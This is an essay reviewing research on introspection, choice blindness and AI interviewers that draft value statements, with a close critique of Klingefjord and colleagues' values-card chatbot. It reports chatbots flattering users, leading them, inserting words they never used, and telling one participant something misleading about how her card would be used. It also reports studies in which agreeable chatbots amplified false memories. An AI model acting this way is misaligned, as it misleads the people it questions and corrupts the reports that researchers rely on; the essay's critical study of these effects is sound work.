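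After two of the swaps, the experimenter asked the student to look carefully at the photograph and say why they had chosen it. After the other swap, the photograph stayed face down while the experimenter interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes about the few seconds they had spent choosing. The student turned it over only after the interview. The interview followed the first swap for some students and the second or third for others. If a student objected to a photograph as soon as they saw it, the experimenter ended the trials so that the student wouldn't start looking for swaps. At the end, the researchers asked whether the students had noticed anything odd, explained the trick and asked which photographs they thought had been swapped.

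| Student's reaction to the swap | After a plain question | After an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Objected on seeing the photograph | 5 (10%) | 8 (32%) |
| Said at the end that they had noticed, and clearly identified the photograph | 4 (8%) | 9 (36%) |
| Gave weaker signs of having noticed | 7 (15%) | 3 (12%) |
| Did not notice | 32 (67%) | 5 (20%) |

Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% after a plain question. If only the stronger signs of detection are counted, the figures fall to 68% and 19%. Petitmengin and colleagues give slightly different totals elsewhere in the paper, but the difference is too small to matter.

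The overall percentages are not perfectly comparable, because students who objected early left before the later swaps. The first swap doesn't have this problem, since all 30 students reached it. Eight of the nine students interviewed at that point detected the swap, compared with nine of the 21 who were asked a plain question. These groups are small, but the gap is about as large as in the full results.

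The students didn't know which choices an interview would follow, so they can't have studied those faces harder in preparation. They also spent no longer on those choices. The five students who objected straight after a plain question had looked at the faces for an average of 10.8 seconds before choosing, and the eight who objected after an interview had looked for 3.1 seconds. Something that happened after the choice must have helped these eight.

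### Remembering the face or knowing the reason

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their own decision processes. They argue that a student who can spot the wrong photograph after 40 minutes must reliably remember the moment of choosing, so the student's description of how they chose is reliable too.

This doesn't follow, because a student can catch a swap by remembering the face without knowing the reason for the choice. Petitmengin and colleagues themselves think students detected more swaps because the interviewer kept asking them to picture the faces again.

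The interviews suggest that people can miss a swap even when they truthfully report how they chose. Some students said they had compared features, such as the eyes or hair, and others said they had gone by the feeling each face gave them. All the students who missed the swap after an interview said they had gone by feeling. Nearly all of those who detected it said they had compared features, at least in part.

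The reverse can happen too. Petitmengin and colleagues publish the full interview with a student called Rodolphe, who had chosen in two seconds. Over 17 minutes, he described a frustration, felt in his lungs, that he hadn't met more women like the one in the photograph. He then described a tall photographer taking her picture, probably in a small town. When the interviewer asked whether she was sitting or standing, he said she was on a high bar stool. He admitted, "I exacerbate all these things for you to understand". Yet when he turned over the photograph, he immediately said, correctly, that it was not the one he had chosen.

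Rodolphe clearly remembered the face, but it is hard to believe that everything he described happened in two seconds. He probably made up some of it when the interviewer kept asking for more. Petitmengin and colleagues regard coherence as a strong sign that an account is authentic, but people can also imagine a coherent scene.

Some of what the students said about choosing matches independent evidence. Those who described the choice as easy had taken 1.2 seconds on average, and those who described it as difficult had taken 4.5 seconds. That is encouraging, although it is easier to notice that a choice was hard than to notice what decided it. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest a more demanding test: comparing the order in which people say they looked at the faces with a recording of their eye movements.

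Students also said much more in the interviews, an average of 2,900 words compared with 208 after a plain question, and used "I" about twice as often per thousand words. Petitmengin and colleagues take this as a sign that students were attending to how they chose. But the interviewer kept asking "how do you do this?", so the students may partly have followed the wording of the questions.

### Could the interview have given the swap away?

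The experimenter who swapped the photographs also conducted the interviews, and so knew that the photograph on the table was the wrong one. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the interviewer had never suggested what the chosen face looked like. They considered using a second experimenter who wouldn't know about the swap, but wanted to keep to the original procedure.

Spending half an hour on one photograph would have drawn attention to it, even if the interviewer gave nothing away. When the researchers asked at the end which photographs they had swapped, one student answered, "This was when you asked me a lot of questions". All the interviews they report followed a swap, so a student who guessed that the interview was connected with the trick would have been right. This could explain some of the detections at the end, but not why some students objected as soon as they turned the photograph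 over.

We also don't know how often a student would have rejected the right photograph after an interview. A person's mental picture of a face may change over half an hour, especially if they add a body, a room and a photographer to it. To find out, researchers would have to interview some students without swapping the photographs.

The interview may also have made students more willing to speak up. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found that many people notice swaps without mentioning them. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore typed explanations of their choices. While typing, 37.5% objected to at least one swap, and this rose to 75% when they were asked a general question about problems after the task. Petitmengin and colleagues asked all their students such questions, so this can't explain the whole difference.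 But after half an hour with someone who takes their memory seriously, students may find it easier to say that a photograph is wrong.

A better experiment would include a group who pictured the two faces for just as long without describing how they chose. If they detected as many swaps as the people who were interviewed, the questions about choosing would have added nothing to detection. The interviewer also wouldn't know the right answer. *Neurophenomenology revisited* describes a "double blind interview" of this kind, proposed by Froese, Gould and Seth. A person briefly sees a crowded display, of which people can usually report only about four items, and an interviewer who hasn't seen it tries to help them report more. This would show whether the interview improves memory for what people saw, but not whether they know why they chose something.

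### Witnesses, fire commanders and beepers

Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman designed a similar technique, the cognitive interview, in the 1980s to help police question witnesses. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again, report every detail, however trivial, and go through the events in a different order or from another person's viewpoint. In experiments, people usually remember considerably more correct details this way, along with a few more wrong ones. Researchers can count both because they know what happened in the event they staged or filmed, but they have no such record of Judith's reasons.

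Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method through interviews with fire commanders. The commander chooses one difficult incident, tells the story and works out a timeline with the interviewer. They then return to each decision, and the interviewer asks what the commander noticed, what the aim was and which other options came to mind. Finally, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a less experienced person might have done. The method draws out a great deal of expertise, but the answers to the "what if" questions are judgments rather than memories.

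Hurlburt's Descriptive Experience Sampling uses a beeper to choose which moments to ask about. A person typically carries the beeper for a day, notes down what was in their experience at each of about six beeps, and discusses the notes with a trained interviewer that day or the next (Carmon, Bersch and colleagues, 2026, *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale*). The interviewer asks what, if anything, the person was experiencing when the beep sounded, to avoid assuming there was a thought or a feeling. The person does this on several days and gets better with practice.

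Hurlburt, who invented Descriptive Experience Sampling, distinguishes it from Vermersch's and Petitmengin's interviews in *Descriptive Experience Sampling, the Explicitation Interview, and Pristine Experience* (2011). One obvious difference is that a beeper picks the moment at random, so Judith can't choose one that fits what she believes about herself. But a random beep will almost never catch her deciding on a flat, so the method is better for finding out what she thinks about on an ordinary day. To study her choices, a researcher would have to time the beeps to go off during viewings.

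### Does training make reports trustworthy?

In their 2007 book *Describing Inner Experience?*, Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel interviewed a young woman they call Melanie about moments when her beeper had sounded, and debated how much of her account to believe.

Hurlburt thinks people are often wrong when they generalize about their inner lives but can describe a single moment well if an interviewer helps them set aside their assumptions. He was willing to believe most of what Melanie said after careful questioning. Schwitzgebel thinks people make serious mistakes even about their current experience. He still doubted much of Melanie's account because her own theories, the interviewers' questions and her wish to give a good answer could all have shaped it, and nobody could compare it with the original experience.

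In *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) concede that one person's report may be flawed if researchers take it as a complete and objective description of what went on in that person's mind. *The lived experience of remembering a ‘good’ interview* adds that people in a micro-phenomenological interview re-enact an experience rather than fully recover it.

*Scientific Methods Must Be Public* defends the beeper method as a public one, and argues that both Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel implicitly treat it that way. Other researchers can learn and use the procedure, and Hurlburt has published several hundred hours of interviews, so they can catch an interviewer who puts words into people's mouths. These checks don't settle whether the reports are true, since interviewers with the same training may make the same mistakes.

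Schwitzgebel's doubts are most serious for fine details, such as whether Judith pictured the sun in colour. Hurlburt's approach is more convincing for simpler matters, such as whether she was thinking about the bookcase or the rent, and these simpler matters are more important to someone studying choices. Neither position implies that Judith can tell which of these thoughts decided her choice.

### How delay affects the memory of a choice

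People remember their own answers for longer than choice blindness might suggest. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked, from 1 to 10. The researchers then showed them their ratings with three of them changed by three points, and people objected to about 41% of the changes. Later in the same session, the researchers told them that some ratings were false and asked them to recall the originals.

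People recalled 46% of their ratings exactly, whether or not the researchers had changed them, and gave the false number in only 3% of the changed cases. Those who had missed a change remembered the original 43% of the time, not significantly less than the 52% for those who had caught it. However, answers were further from the original when the researchers had changed the rating, and tended to move in the direction of the change. Some people may also have rated the faces afresh instead of remembering.

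An interviewer who shows Judith a faulty record can therefore still ask for her original answer, even if she didn't object to the record. But this experiment lasted a single session, and Petitmengin and colleagues interviewed students right away, so neither study shows what Judith would remember about a viewing six months earlier. Carmon and colleagues cite evidence that reports given afterwards differ systematically from reports given at the time, even after a short interval. By November, Judith may also remember the story she has told her friends better than the viewing itself. An interviewer who can't talk to her on the same day can ask for photographs, messages or notes from the time.

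### Software that conducts the interview

Same-day interviews are hard to arrange because few people are trained to conduct them, and studies using Hurlburt's method rarely have more than ten participants. Carmon and colleagues, who include Hurlburt, have built an AI interviewer, based on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, that can question a person immediately after a beep.

They first told a language model to read Hurlburt's interviews and imitate him, which worked badly. The model strayed from the moment of the beep, missed unclear descriptions, accepted answers too easily and tended to say what would please the person. An interviewer with these faults would probably have accepted Judith's answer that "light was the main thing" and praised her self-knowledge.

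The researchers then broke Hurlburt's method into explicit steps. Before each question, the model judges the person's last answer on eleven points, such as whether it is about the exact moment of the beep and whether the person experienced something or only inferred it. The model sorts details into those that were in the experience, those that were not and those still uncertain, and new details normally start as uncertain. It does not treat a fluent answer as a sign that the person is in touch with the experience. It asks one question at a time, avoids praise and accepts "I don't know".

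Carmon and colleagues compared the software's choice of questions with Hurlburt's in old transcripts, had Hurlburt review its interviews, and tested it on simulated participants and on researchers. They haven't yet compared its interviews with those of human experts, so there is no evidence that people describe their experience as accurately to the software as to an expert. The software also accepts only words, which may disadvantage people who find it hard to describe their experience.

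Other software interviews people about their opinions, decisions or memories. Carmon and colleagues mention a chatbot that uses the cognitive interview with witnesses, and a study by Geiecke and Jaravel that rated AI interviews as comparable in quality to those of an average human expert. A good rating doesn't show that the answers are true, however. The witness chatbot is easier to test, because researchers can show people a filmed event and count what they get right. To test an interviewer that asks about choices, they could repeat the experiment with swapped photographs. They would need to include some unswapped photographs, and the software would not need a record of which were swapped.

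## Turning an interview into a values card

Carmon and colleagues' software asks what a person experienced at one moment and accepts "I don't know" as an answer. The interviewer that Klingefjord and colleagues built in 2023 instead starts from a person's opinion on a contentious question and tries to find a value behind it. It writes that value on a card that developers could use to train a language model.

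### What counts as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues base their account of choosing on research into how people search through options. On this account, a person makes many small decisions to keep or drop an option, each based on some criterion, so what she attends to is related to how she chooses. They call each criterion an attentional policy. Some policies are constitutive, meaning that they matter to her as part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive policies that often go together in the same kind of choice. Judith attends to the rent, the morning sun and the corners where a visitor could read, but only the sun and the corners would belong to her value.

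This definition is meant to be more precise than a word like "honesty", for which Klingefjord and colleagues give three different cards. A person with the card "Honest Exchange" attends to how her listener might misunderstand her. A person with "Embodied Authenticity" attends to whether her body feels open or tense as she speaks. The third card, in paraphrase, looks like this:

| Part of the card | "Epistemic Humility" |
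|---|---|
| Summary | Match what I say to the strength of the evidence, and change my mind readily |
| First item | Doubts about a claim that come from the limits of my methods |
| Second item | Humility when I admit where my understanding ends |
| Third item | Clarity from separating facts from speculation |
| Fourth item | The sense of purpose I feel when I revise a belief because of counter-evidence |

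Some of these are not obviously criteria. Doubts about a method can help someone decide what to say, but she would normally feel the sense of purpose after revising her belief. She might choose by looking forward to that feeling, but an interviewer would have to ask her.

The definition also combines several meanings of "I paid attention to the light." If Judith's card is right, she thinks about daylight when she chooses a home, daylight affects her choice, and she believes it deserves her attention. She can speak with most authority about the last.

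### From a contentious question to a card

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January used. Participants then said what ChatGPT should consider when it replies.

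People usually answer such questions with goals, rules or slogans, so GPT-4 interviewed the participants to find out what they attend to. It had four lines of questioning to draw on:

- **Similar choices.** The chatbot usually starts by asking what the person pays attention to when she chooses by the value she is describing.
- **The good behind a rule.** If she answers with a rule or slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule protects, and what she attends to in deciding that the rule is right.
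- **Personal history.** If she can't answer, it can ask for a time when she lived by this value or a similar one, and what she attended to then.
- **Role models.** If she has no such story, it can ask about someone she admires and what that person would attend to.

Suppose Judith is advising someone whose rent takes half their wages, and she types "Nobody should live in a basement." The chatbot could ask what living above ground makes possible, and she might mention breakfast in the sun. It could then ask about a time she chose a home with that in mind.

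The chatbot's instructions also tell it to check that the person cares about each criterion for its own sake. A second prompt then turns the criteria into a card, which the person can edit until she is satisfied. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants got as far as a card. The whole process, including judging other people's cards and reading short stories about people who moved from one value to another, took a median of 15 minutes. Petitmengin and colleagues' interviews about a few seconds of choosing all took longer.

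Before showing someone her card, the software looks for similar cards from earlier participants. It compares only the lists of criteria, and a language model judges whether two cards express the same value. One test is whether two people, each told to follow one of the cards, would attend to exactly the same things. If the cards match, the software shows her the earlier card and asks how well it represents what she cares about. The 500 participants ended up with 85 distinct values.

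Merging cards makes it possible to say that two people share a value, but a participant may then approve a card that GPT-4 drafted from a stranger's interview. If Judith had mentioned the hour when the sun reaches her kitchen table, her card could be merged into someone else's card about natural light and lose that sign of her own memory.

### What each step requires a person to know

The steps require different kinds of knowledge. They also fit different readings of a value statement, which can describe past choices or a disposition that later choices will show, or can express a commitment.

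| Step | What the person needs to know | Reading it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | What she thinks a good reply would consider | Commitment |
| Similar choices | What she usually attends to | Disposition |
| The good behind a rule | Why she thinks the rule is right | Commitment |
| Personal history | What she attended to on one occasion | History |
| Role models | What someone else would attend to | Commitment |
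| Check that a criterion is not just a means | Whether attending to it matters to her in itself | Commitment |
| Approving the card | Whether the text fits her | Any of the three |
| Merging | Nothing, because the software decides whether cards match | Disposition |

The procedure depends most on introspection when the chatbot asks about similar choices and personal history. Judith is less likely to answer from her theory of herself when asked about a single occasion, but the chatbot is instructed to ask that question only after the earlier ones have failed. When it asks about a role model, Judith has to guess at someone else's mind, as the observers did in Nisbett and Bellows' experiment.

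So a person can get a complete card without describing any choice she has made. Nothing on her card would distinguish it from one based on three decisions that another person remembered.

People are probably better at answering the check on means and ends, because it calls for an evaluation, and even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own evaluations. But a criterion can matter a great deal to Judith without having influenced where she lives.

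Klingefjord and colleagues do not discuss how accurate people's answers are likely to be. Their paper cites no psychological research on introspection, even after its April 2024 revision. It does cite Fiery Cushman, who had already studied what people can report about their moral judgments, and Adam Morris, who later studied what people can report about their choices. But it cites them for other work, such as a study of how people come up with options.

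### One interview, answer by answer

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one complete interview. The participant chose the question about abortion, and a language model rated her first answer the most ideological of all the answers to it. The transcript doesn't support their claim that the process gathered her constitutive attentional policies.

She began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that abortion is murder. The chatbot replied that she seemed to believe in "aligning actions according to religious teachings", its own phrase, which left out the baby's pain, and asked for a personal story. She answered with a commandment instead, so the chatbot asked about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her.

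She replied that she had once thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian, but she "would have gotten an abortion" because she was at college and thinking more about herself. She was describing a choice she believes she would have made, so she had no memory of making it. Her faith did not guide her in this story. The chatbot told her she had been "torn between your personal situation and your faith", which she hadn't said, and then asked what she paid attention to when she thought about that time.

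This replaced a question about what she attended to then with one about what she thinks now. She said she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. She gave her most informative answer when the chatbot asked what she attended to in such moments of reflection. She said that she thinks of how others would feel, that she remembers being scared and worried, and that she "did not fully consider the full outcome of" her actions.

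The chatbot summarised this by saying that she makes decisions by paying attention to her fear and worry, considering other people's feelings and reflecting on the full outcomes. But she had said that she didn't reflect on the full outcomes on the only occasion she described. She didn't correct the summary, perhaps because it was true of her by then. She added that these things would help "if I remember to look to the bible for guidance".

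Finally, the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both, mostly in the chatbot's words. This may have been the check that her criteria were more than a means to an end. If so, it didn't establish that, because she described reading the Bible as something that helps her make decisions. She may well also regard it as part of living well, but the chatbot never asked her whether she did.

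GPT-4 then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", with four items.

| Item on the card | Closest source in her answers | Closest source in the chatbot's questions |
|---|---|---|
| "SITUATIONS where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions" | She looks to the Bible for guidance when she remembers to, but her one example went the other way | A request for a decision in which "your faith guided you" |
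| "FEELINGS of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles" | None. She mentioned fear, worry and confidence | None |
| "ACTIONS that align with the user's religious beliefs" | "Do what Jesus would want you to do" | "aligning actions according to religious teachings" |
| "CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs" | She had not considered the outcome of her actions | A summary saying that she reflects on outcomes |

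The item about actions has some basis in what she said, though the wording is the chatbot's. The item about consequences changes her meaning, because she was talking about the outcome of an abortion, not of disobeying her religion. Neither she nor the chatbot mentioned loyalty or blessing. GPT-4 probably added them because religious people often describe such feelings, so the kind of shared theory that Nisbett and Wilson had in mind came from the software rather than from the woman.

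The card also leaves out her change of mind, the baby, and how others would feel, which was the clearest example in the interview of something she attends to. Its four items list what ChatGPT should notice about a user, not what she attends to.

When she saw the card, she wrote "Yes exactly", but added that this applied only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate hers. The objection was serious, because the card's summary tells ChatGPT to help users adhere to whatever religion they have. The chatbot didn't reword the card but told her that it was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. This was misleading, since Klingefjord and colleagues were collecting cards to shape how a model responds to everyone. She said she was not satisfied. The chatbot asked again, this time only about her own conversations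 with ChatGPT. She agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

Nothing supports the card as an account of her past, and the one episode she described counts against it. Its accuracy as a prediction depends on her remembering to open the Bible. She does seem committed to living by her faith, but the card also commits her to helping people of other faiths live by theirs, which she twice refused.

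One interview can't show how often this happens, and a newer model might follow its instructions better than GPT-4 did in 2023. But Klingefjord and colleagues chose this interview to show how the process gets from a slogan to a value.

### Are values cards hard to fake?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values, as they define them, are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate" than slogans. They say a person becomes familiar with the path of attention that goes with a value only by acting on that value regularly, so a rousing speech or social pressure is less likely to make her claim a value she has never acted on. They limit the claim to well-meaning participants and leave malicious ones for later work.

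A nurse who has sat with many frightened patients can probably name signs of fear that a politician praising compassion would miss. If an interviewer asked both for details and wrote down only what they said, the nurse's values card would probably be better.

But the participant doesn't have to supply the details, because GPT-4 drafts the card and has learned from text what compassionate people notice. The woman in the transcript gave little detail and still received a card with four items. A participant with no experience of a value can also describe a role model. People can often work out what someone else attends to even without help, as Morris and colleagues' observers did.

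Practice can also make it harder for people to describe what they attend to, as Ericsson and Simon noted of chess grandmasters. An experienced nurse may calm a patient without being able to say what she noticed, while a student who has just read a textbook on bedside manner can list everything to look for. An interview that rewards a detailed list could therefore favour the student.

Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first answer was. These ratings were unrelated to how strongly participants later agreed that their values expressed what they cared about, which suggests that people who started with slogans did not feel misrepresented. It doesn't show that they had ever chosen by the values on their cards, because someone who had just accepted an appealing but invented card would also agree.

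A direct test would ask some people to describe a value they live by and others to describe one they have only read about, with the same interviewer and the same amount of time. If judges who didn't know which was which could tell the cards apart, living by a value would affect how people describe it in a way that is hard to imitate. The judges should also try to sort the interview transcripts, since drafting the cards might remove a difference that was there in people's own words.

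The argument is also limited to people who claim values under pressure, but sincere mistakes may be the larger risk. For example, a tenant might believe she chooses homes for their daylight when she has always taken the cheapest one.

### What the authors have said about these risks

Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) anticipated some of these problems in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an August post written before they ran the study. They warned that the chatbot might "lead the witness" by inspiring cards that don't represent a person's true position, or even by planting false values that serve whoever runs the system. They also listed "introspection bias", meaning that the process demands more introspection than voting does and so might favour people who are good at it. They didn't raise the possibility that most people's introspection is inaccurate.

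They promised to collect data on these risks, but the 2024 paper gives no measure of how far the chatbot leads people. Its limitations section discusses model bias only in the stories that GPT-4 writes about people who change their values, not in the interviews.

The August post also shows why the chatbot may lead the person it interviews. Edelman and Klingefjord don't count "white supremacy" as a value, so the chatbot interviews a person who professes it until it finds a relatable motive, such as protecting their community, that the person agrees with. A chatbot with this goal will tend to find a relatable motive whether or not that motive ever guided the person. In a footnote to *OpenAI x DFT*, their October report on the 500 interviews, Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) concede that there isn't always a value beneath a rule, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters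 to the person. The resulting card may be true of the person without explaining the opinion they started with.

The October report also argues that slogans are unlikely to survive the process, because the chatbot repeatedly asks people what they care about more deeply. But repeated questions can lead people to add things, as Petitmengin and colleagues' student Rodolphe probably did.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, where the three authors work, says on an undated page that its chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds, or finding a value that just sounds good". In the published interview, the chatbot checked wording it had proposed itself, mostly by asking the woman whether she agreed. In a talk about the work of Klingefjord and colleagues, the speaker told listeners to ignore a card's title and description, which are generated, and look at the attentional policies.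 But GPT-4 writes the policies too, and loyalty and blessing appeared in them in the woman's interview.

More recently, Edelman and colleagues have concentrated on how to use values once someone has written them down. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate lasting values from fads, addictions and social pressure. One example it gives is describing values as attentional policies. The paper says such models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations.

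Edelman and colleagues argue that a record of preferences can't make this separation. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the record looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. An interview could reveal the difference, but only if she knows which it is, and people may fail to notice pressure from others or not want to admit it. Judith's card can separate her love of daylight from her sister's habit of praising bright flats only if Judith can tell which of them led her to sign the lease.

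## Having a language model draft the value statement

In the interview Klingefjord and colleagues published, the woman's card listed loyalty and blessing, which nobody had mentioned. A model that interviews a person and drafts her value statement can influence it in three ways. Its questions can suggest answers, its words replace hers, and its finished text can prompt her to agree. Researchers have studied all three, though mostly with memories and political opinions rather than values.

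### Questions that suggest the answer

A leading question assumes something the person hasn't said. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people watched a film of a car accident and estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates depended on whether the question said the cars had "hit", "collided" with or "contacted" each other.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested how being questioned by a chatbot affects memory. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, then divided them into four groups. One group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on a form, five of them misleading. For example, people were asked whether there was a camera outside the shop where the robbers dropped off their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. A second group got the same questions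 from a chatbot that followed a script. A third got them from a language model that the researchers had told to agree with people's answers. If someone answered yes to the camera question, the model told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the car, and praised their attention to detail. The last group went straight to the memory test.

| Group | False memories straight away (out of 5) | False memories a week later (out of 5) |
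|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that agreed | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the form did, so the harm came from the misleading questions and the agreement that followed. Chan and colleagues sometimes write that the agreeing chatbot misled 36.4% of users, but the figure is an average of 1.82 out of five questions per user, not the share of users who were misled. The gap between the groups also shrank over the week, because people who had not been misled began making more mistakes. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than people who had not been questioned.

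This was an extreme case, since the researchers deliberately wrote misleading questions and told the chatbot to confirm the answers. But ordinary chatbots also tend to agree with people. The Transmitter describes a March 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 language models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the agreeable answers more and often called the agreeable models "objective" or "fair".

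Suppose a chatbot asks Judith what she noticed about the light when she first walked into the flat. She says it was lovely, and the chatbot replies that natural light seems central to how she feels at home. She hadn't said that it was central, or that she noticed it first. Her memory of her reasons may be easier to influence than a witness's memory of a car, because she may never have had a clear idea of why she liked the flat.

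Asking Judith to picture the scene also risks giving her a false memory. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Scoboria and colleagues of eight studies in which researchers tried to give 423 people a false memory of an event in their own lives. About 30% formed one. Among people who were given a suggestion that included details about them, were asked to imagine the event, and saw no photograph of it, 46% did. An interviewer who takes Judith back to the viewing is also asking her to imagine a scene from her own life, so every detail in it has to come from her.

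### Suggested words and changed opinions

A drafting model also supplies wording, and people's opinions can shift towards the views in it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others got suggestions for how to continue from a language model whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side.

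People who wrote with a model's help were about twice as likely to argue for the side its suggestions favored as people who wrote alone. In a later survey, 45% of those whose model had suggested text favoring social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is small. Laziness doesn't fully explain the results, because people typed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and the model still affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing.

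Few people noticed that the model's suggestions were unbalanced or had influenced them. Of the people who already agreed with the model, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Only about 20% of those who disagreed thought it had influenced their argument.

At the end of the study, Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they had thought about social media before they started writing. They had assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have given similar answers, but the answers leaned towards the model's side by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people apparently remembered their earlier opinion as closer to what they had just written. The effect is small, but it may be the most worrying one in the study for someone collecting reports about past choices.

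Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues, including Jakesch, followed with two more experiments. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people took part in the first, on standardised testing in schools. Suggestions in favour of testing moved people's attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Reading the model's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

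In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how much each person changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking and genetically modified organisms. Those who wrote with the model again moved towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not. Warning some participants beforehand that the model was biased did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others immediately afterwards.

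To see how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded, and interviewed 19 new participants while replaying what each had written. Suggestions tended to arrive before people had worked out what they thought. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People then mostly decided whether they agreed with the suggestions, and many accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". People felt in control because they could always delete the text.

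These accounts are retrospective reports, and by asking "What did this suggestion make you think?" the interviewers assumed that it had made people think something. But the recorded sessions support the accounts. People who saw suggestions about a topic were more likely to write about it, even after accounting for the text they had accepted from the model.

Another participant agreed with points that they "hadn't actually thought of at the time". This does little harm in an opinion essay, because a person can adopt a good argument whenever she meets one, but it matters more in a statement of what someone attends to. If a model proposes "corners where a visitor would want to sit and read", Judith may sincerely agree that such corners are good to have in a home, though she never looked for one.

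The experiments probably overstate the danger in some ways. The researchers made their models argue for one side, which nobody tells a values interviewer to do. *When Stereotypes GTG* points out that paid participants have less reason than ordinary users to make sure that a suggestion matches what they mean. But a model's text can affect Judith even if she doesn't write with the model. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that people who saw a summary at the top or in the middle of a search results page ended up closer to its position than people who saw none.

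### Why people approve the finished text

When the model has finished the card and the person is asked whether it is right, she is likely to say yes, partly because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Agreeing is polite and takes less effort than working out what is wrong. Survey researchers often guard against acquiescence by wording some statements the opposite way, so that someone who agrees with everything contradicts herself. An interviewer who shows Judith one card and asks if it expresses what she cares about has no such check.

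People also accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them a description supposedly based on their answers. They all received the same text, and on the whole they rated it a very good description of themselves. It consisted of general statements, some covering both possibilities, such as being sociable at some times and reserved at others, so students could find little in it to deny.

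A language model can produce the same effect without any intent to deceive. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,501 British adults. For each of three political proposals, people rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote its own paragraph from only one of these three responses, and the researchers asked people to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

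People edited only 23% of the model's paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the model's paragraph to their own. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

For some paragraphs, the model was given only a number for how much someone agreed with a proposal, such as 72 out of 100, and it made up all the reasons. People still edited fewer than 30% of these paragraphs and preferred them to their own more than half the time. Some presumably chose the model's text because it was clearer, since they were asked which paragraph they would use to explain their opinion to someone else. But they could also have removed any reason that wasn't theirs, and they mostly left the text unchanged.

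Röttger and colleagues then had 10,017 other people rate the paragraphs without knowing who had written them. With a model's help, writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more optimistic (9.6) and more extreme in their opinions (4.5), and they seemed more alike. Most writers had said they wouldn't want a model to make them look more extreme, yet they approved the paragraphs that did.

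In the study by Klingefjord and colleagues, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. Given the findings of Forer and Röttger, this percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have felt equally well represented by someone else's card, which recognition tests are designed to measure.

### The case for letting a model draft

Some people struggle to put what they care about into words, and a draft may help them. For about a third of all paragraphs in the main study by Röttger and colleagues, writers said the model had expressed their opinion better than they had. They may be right, because the researchers measured distortion by comparing the model's paragraph with the person's own, and someone who writes hesitantly may seem less sure than she is. The model added about 18 points of confidence for writers whose own paragraphs seemed least confident,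 compared with about 3 points for those who already seemed confident.

Judith might likewise say only "it was nicer", then see a sentence about reading without a lamp and recognise it at once. Participants in the study by Klingefjord and colleagues said they had a better idea of what mattered to them after the process. But people would probably say this whether they had just found the words for an old value or just adopted a new one.

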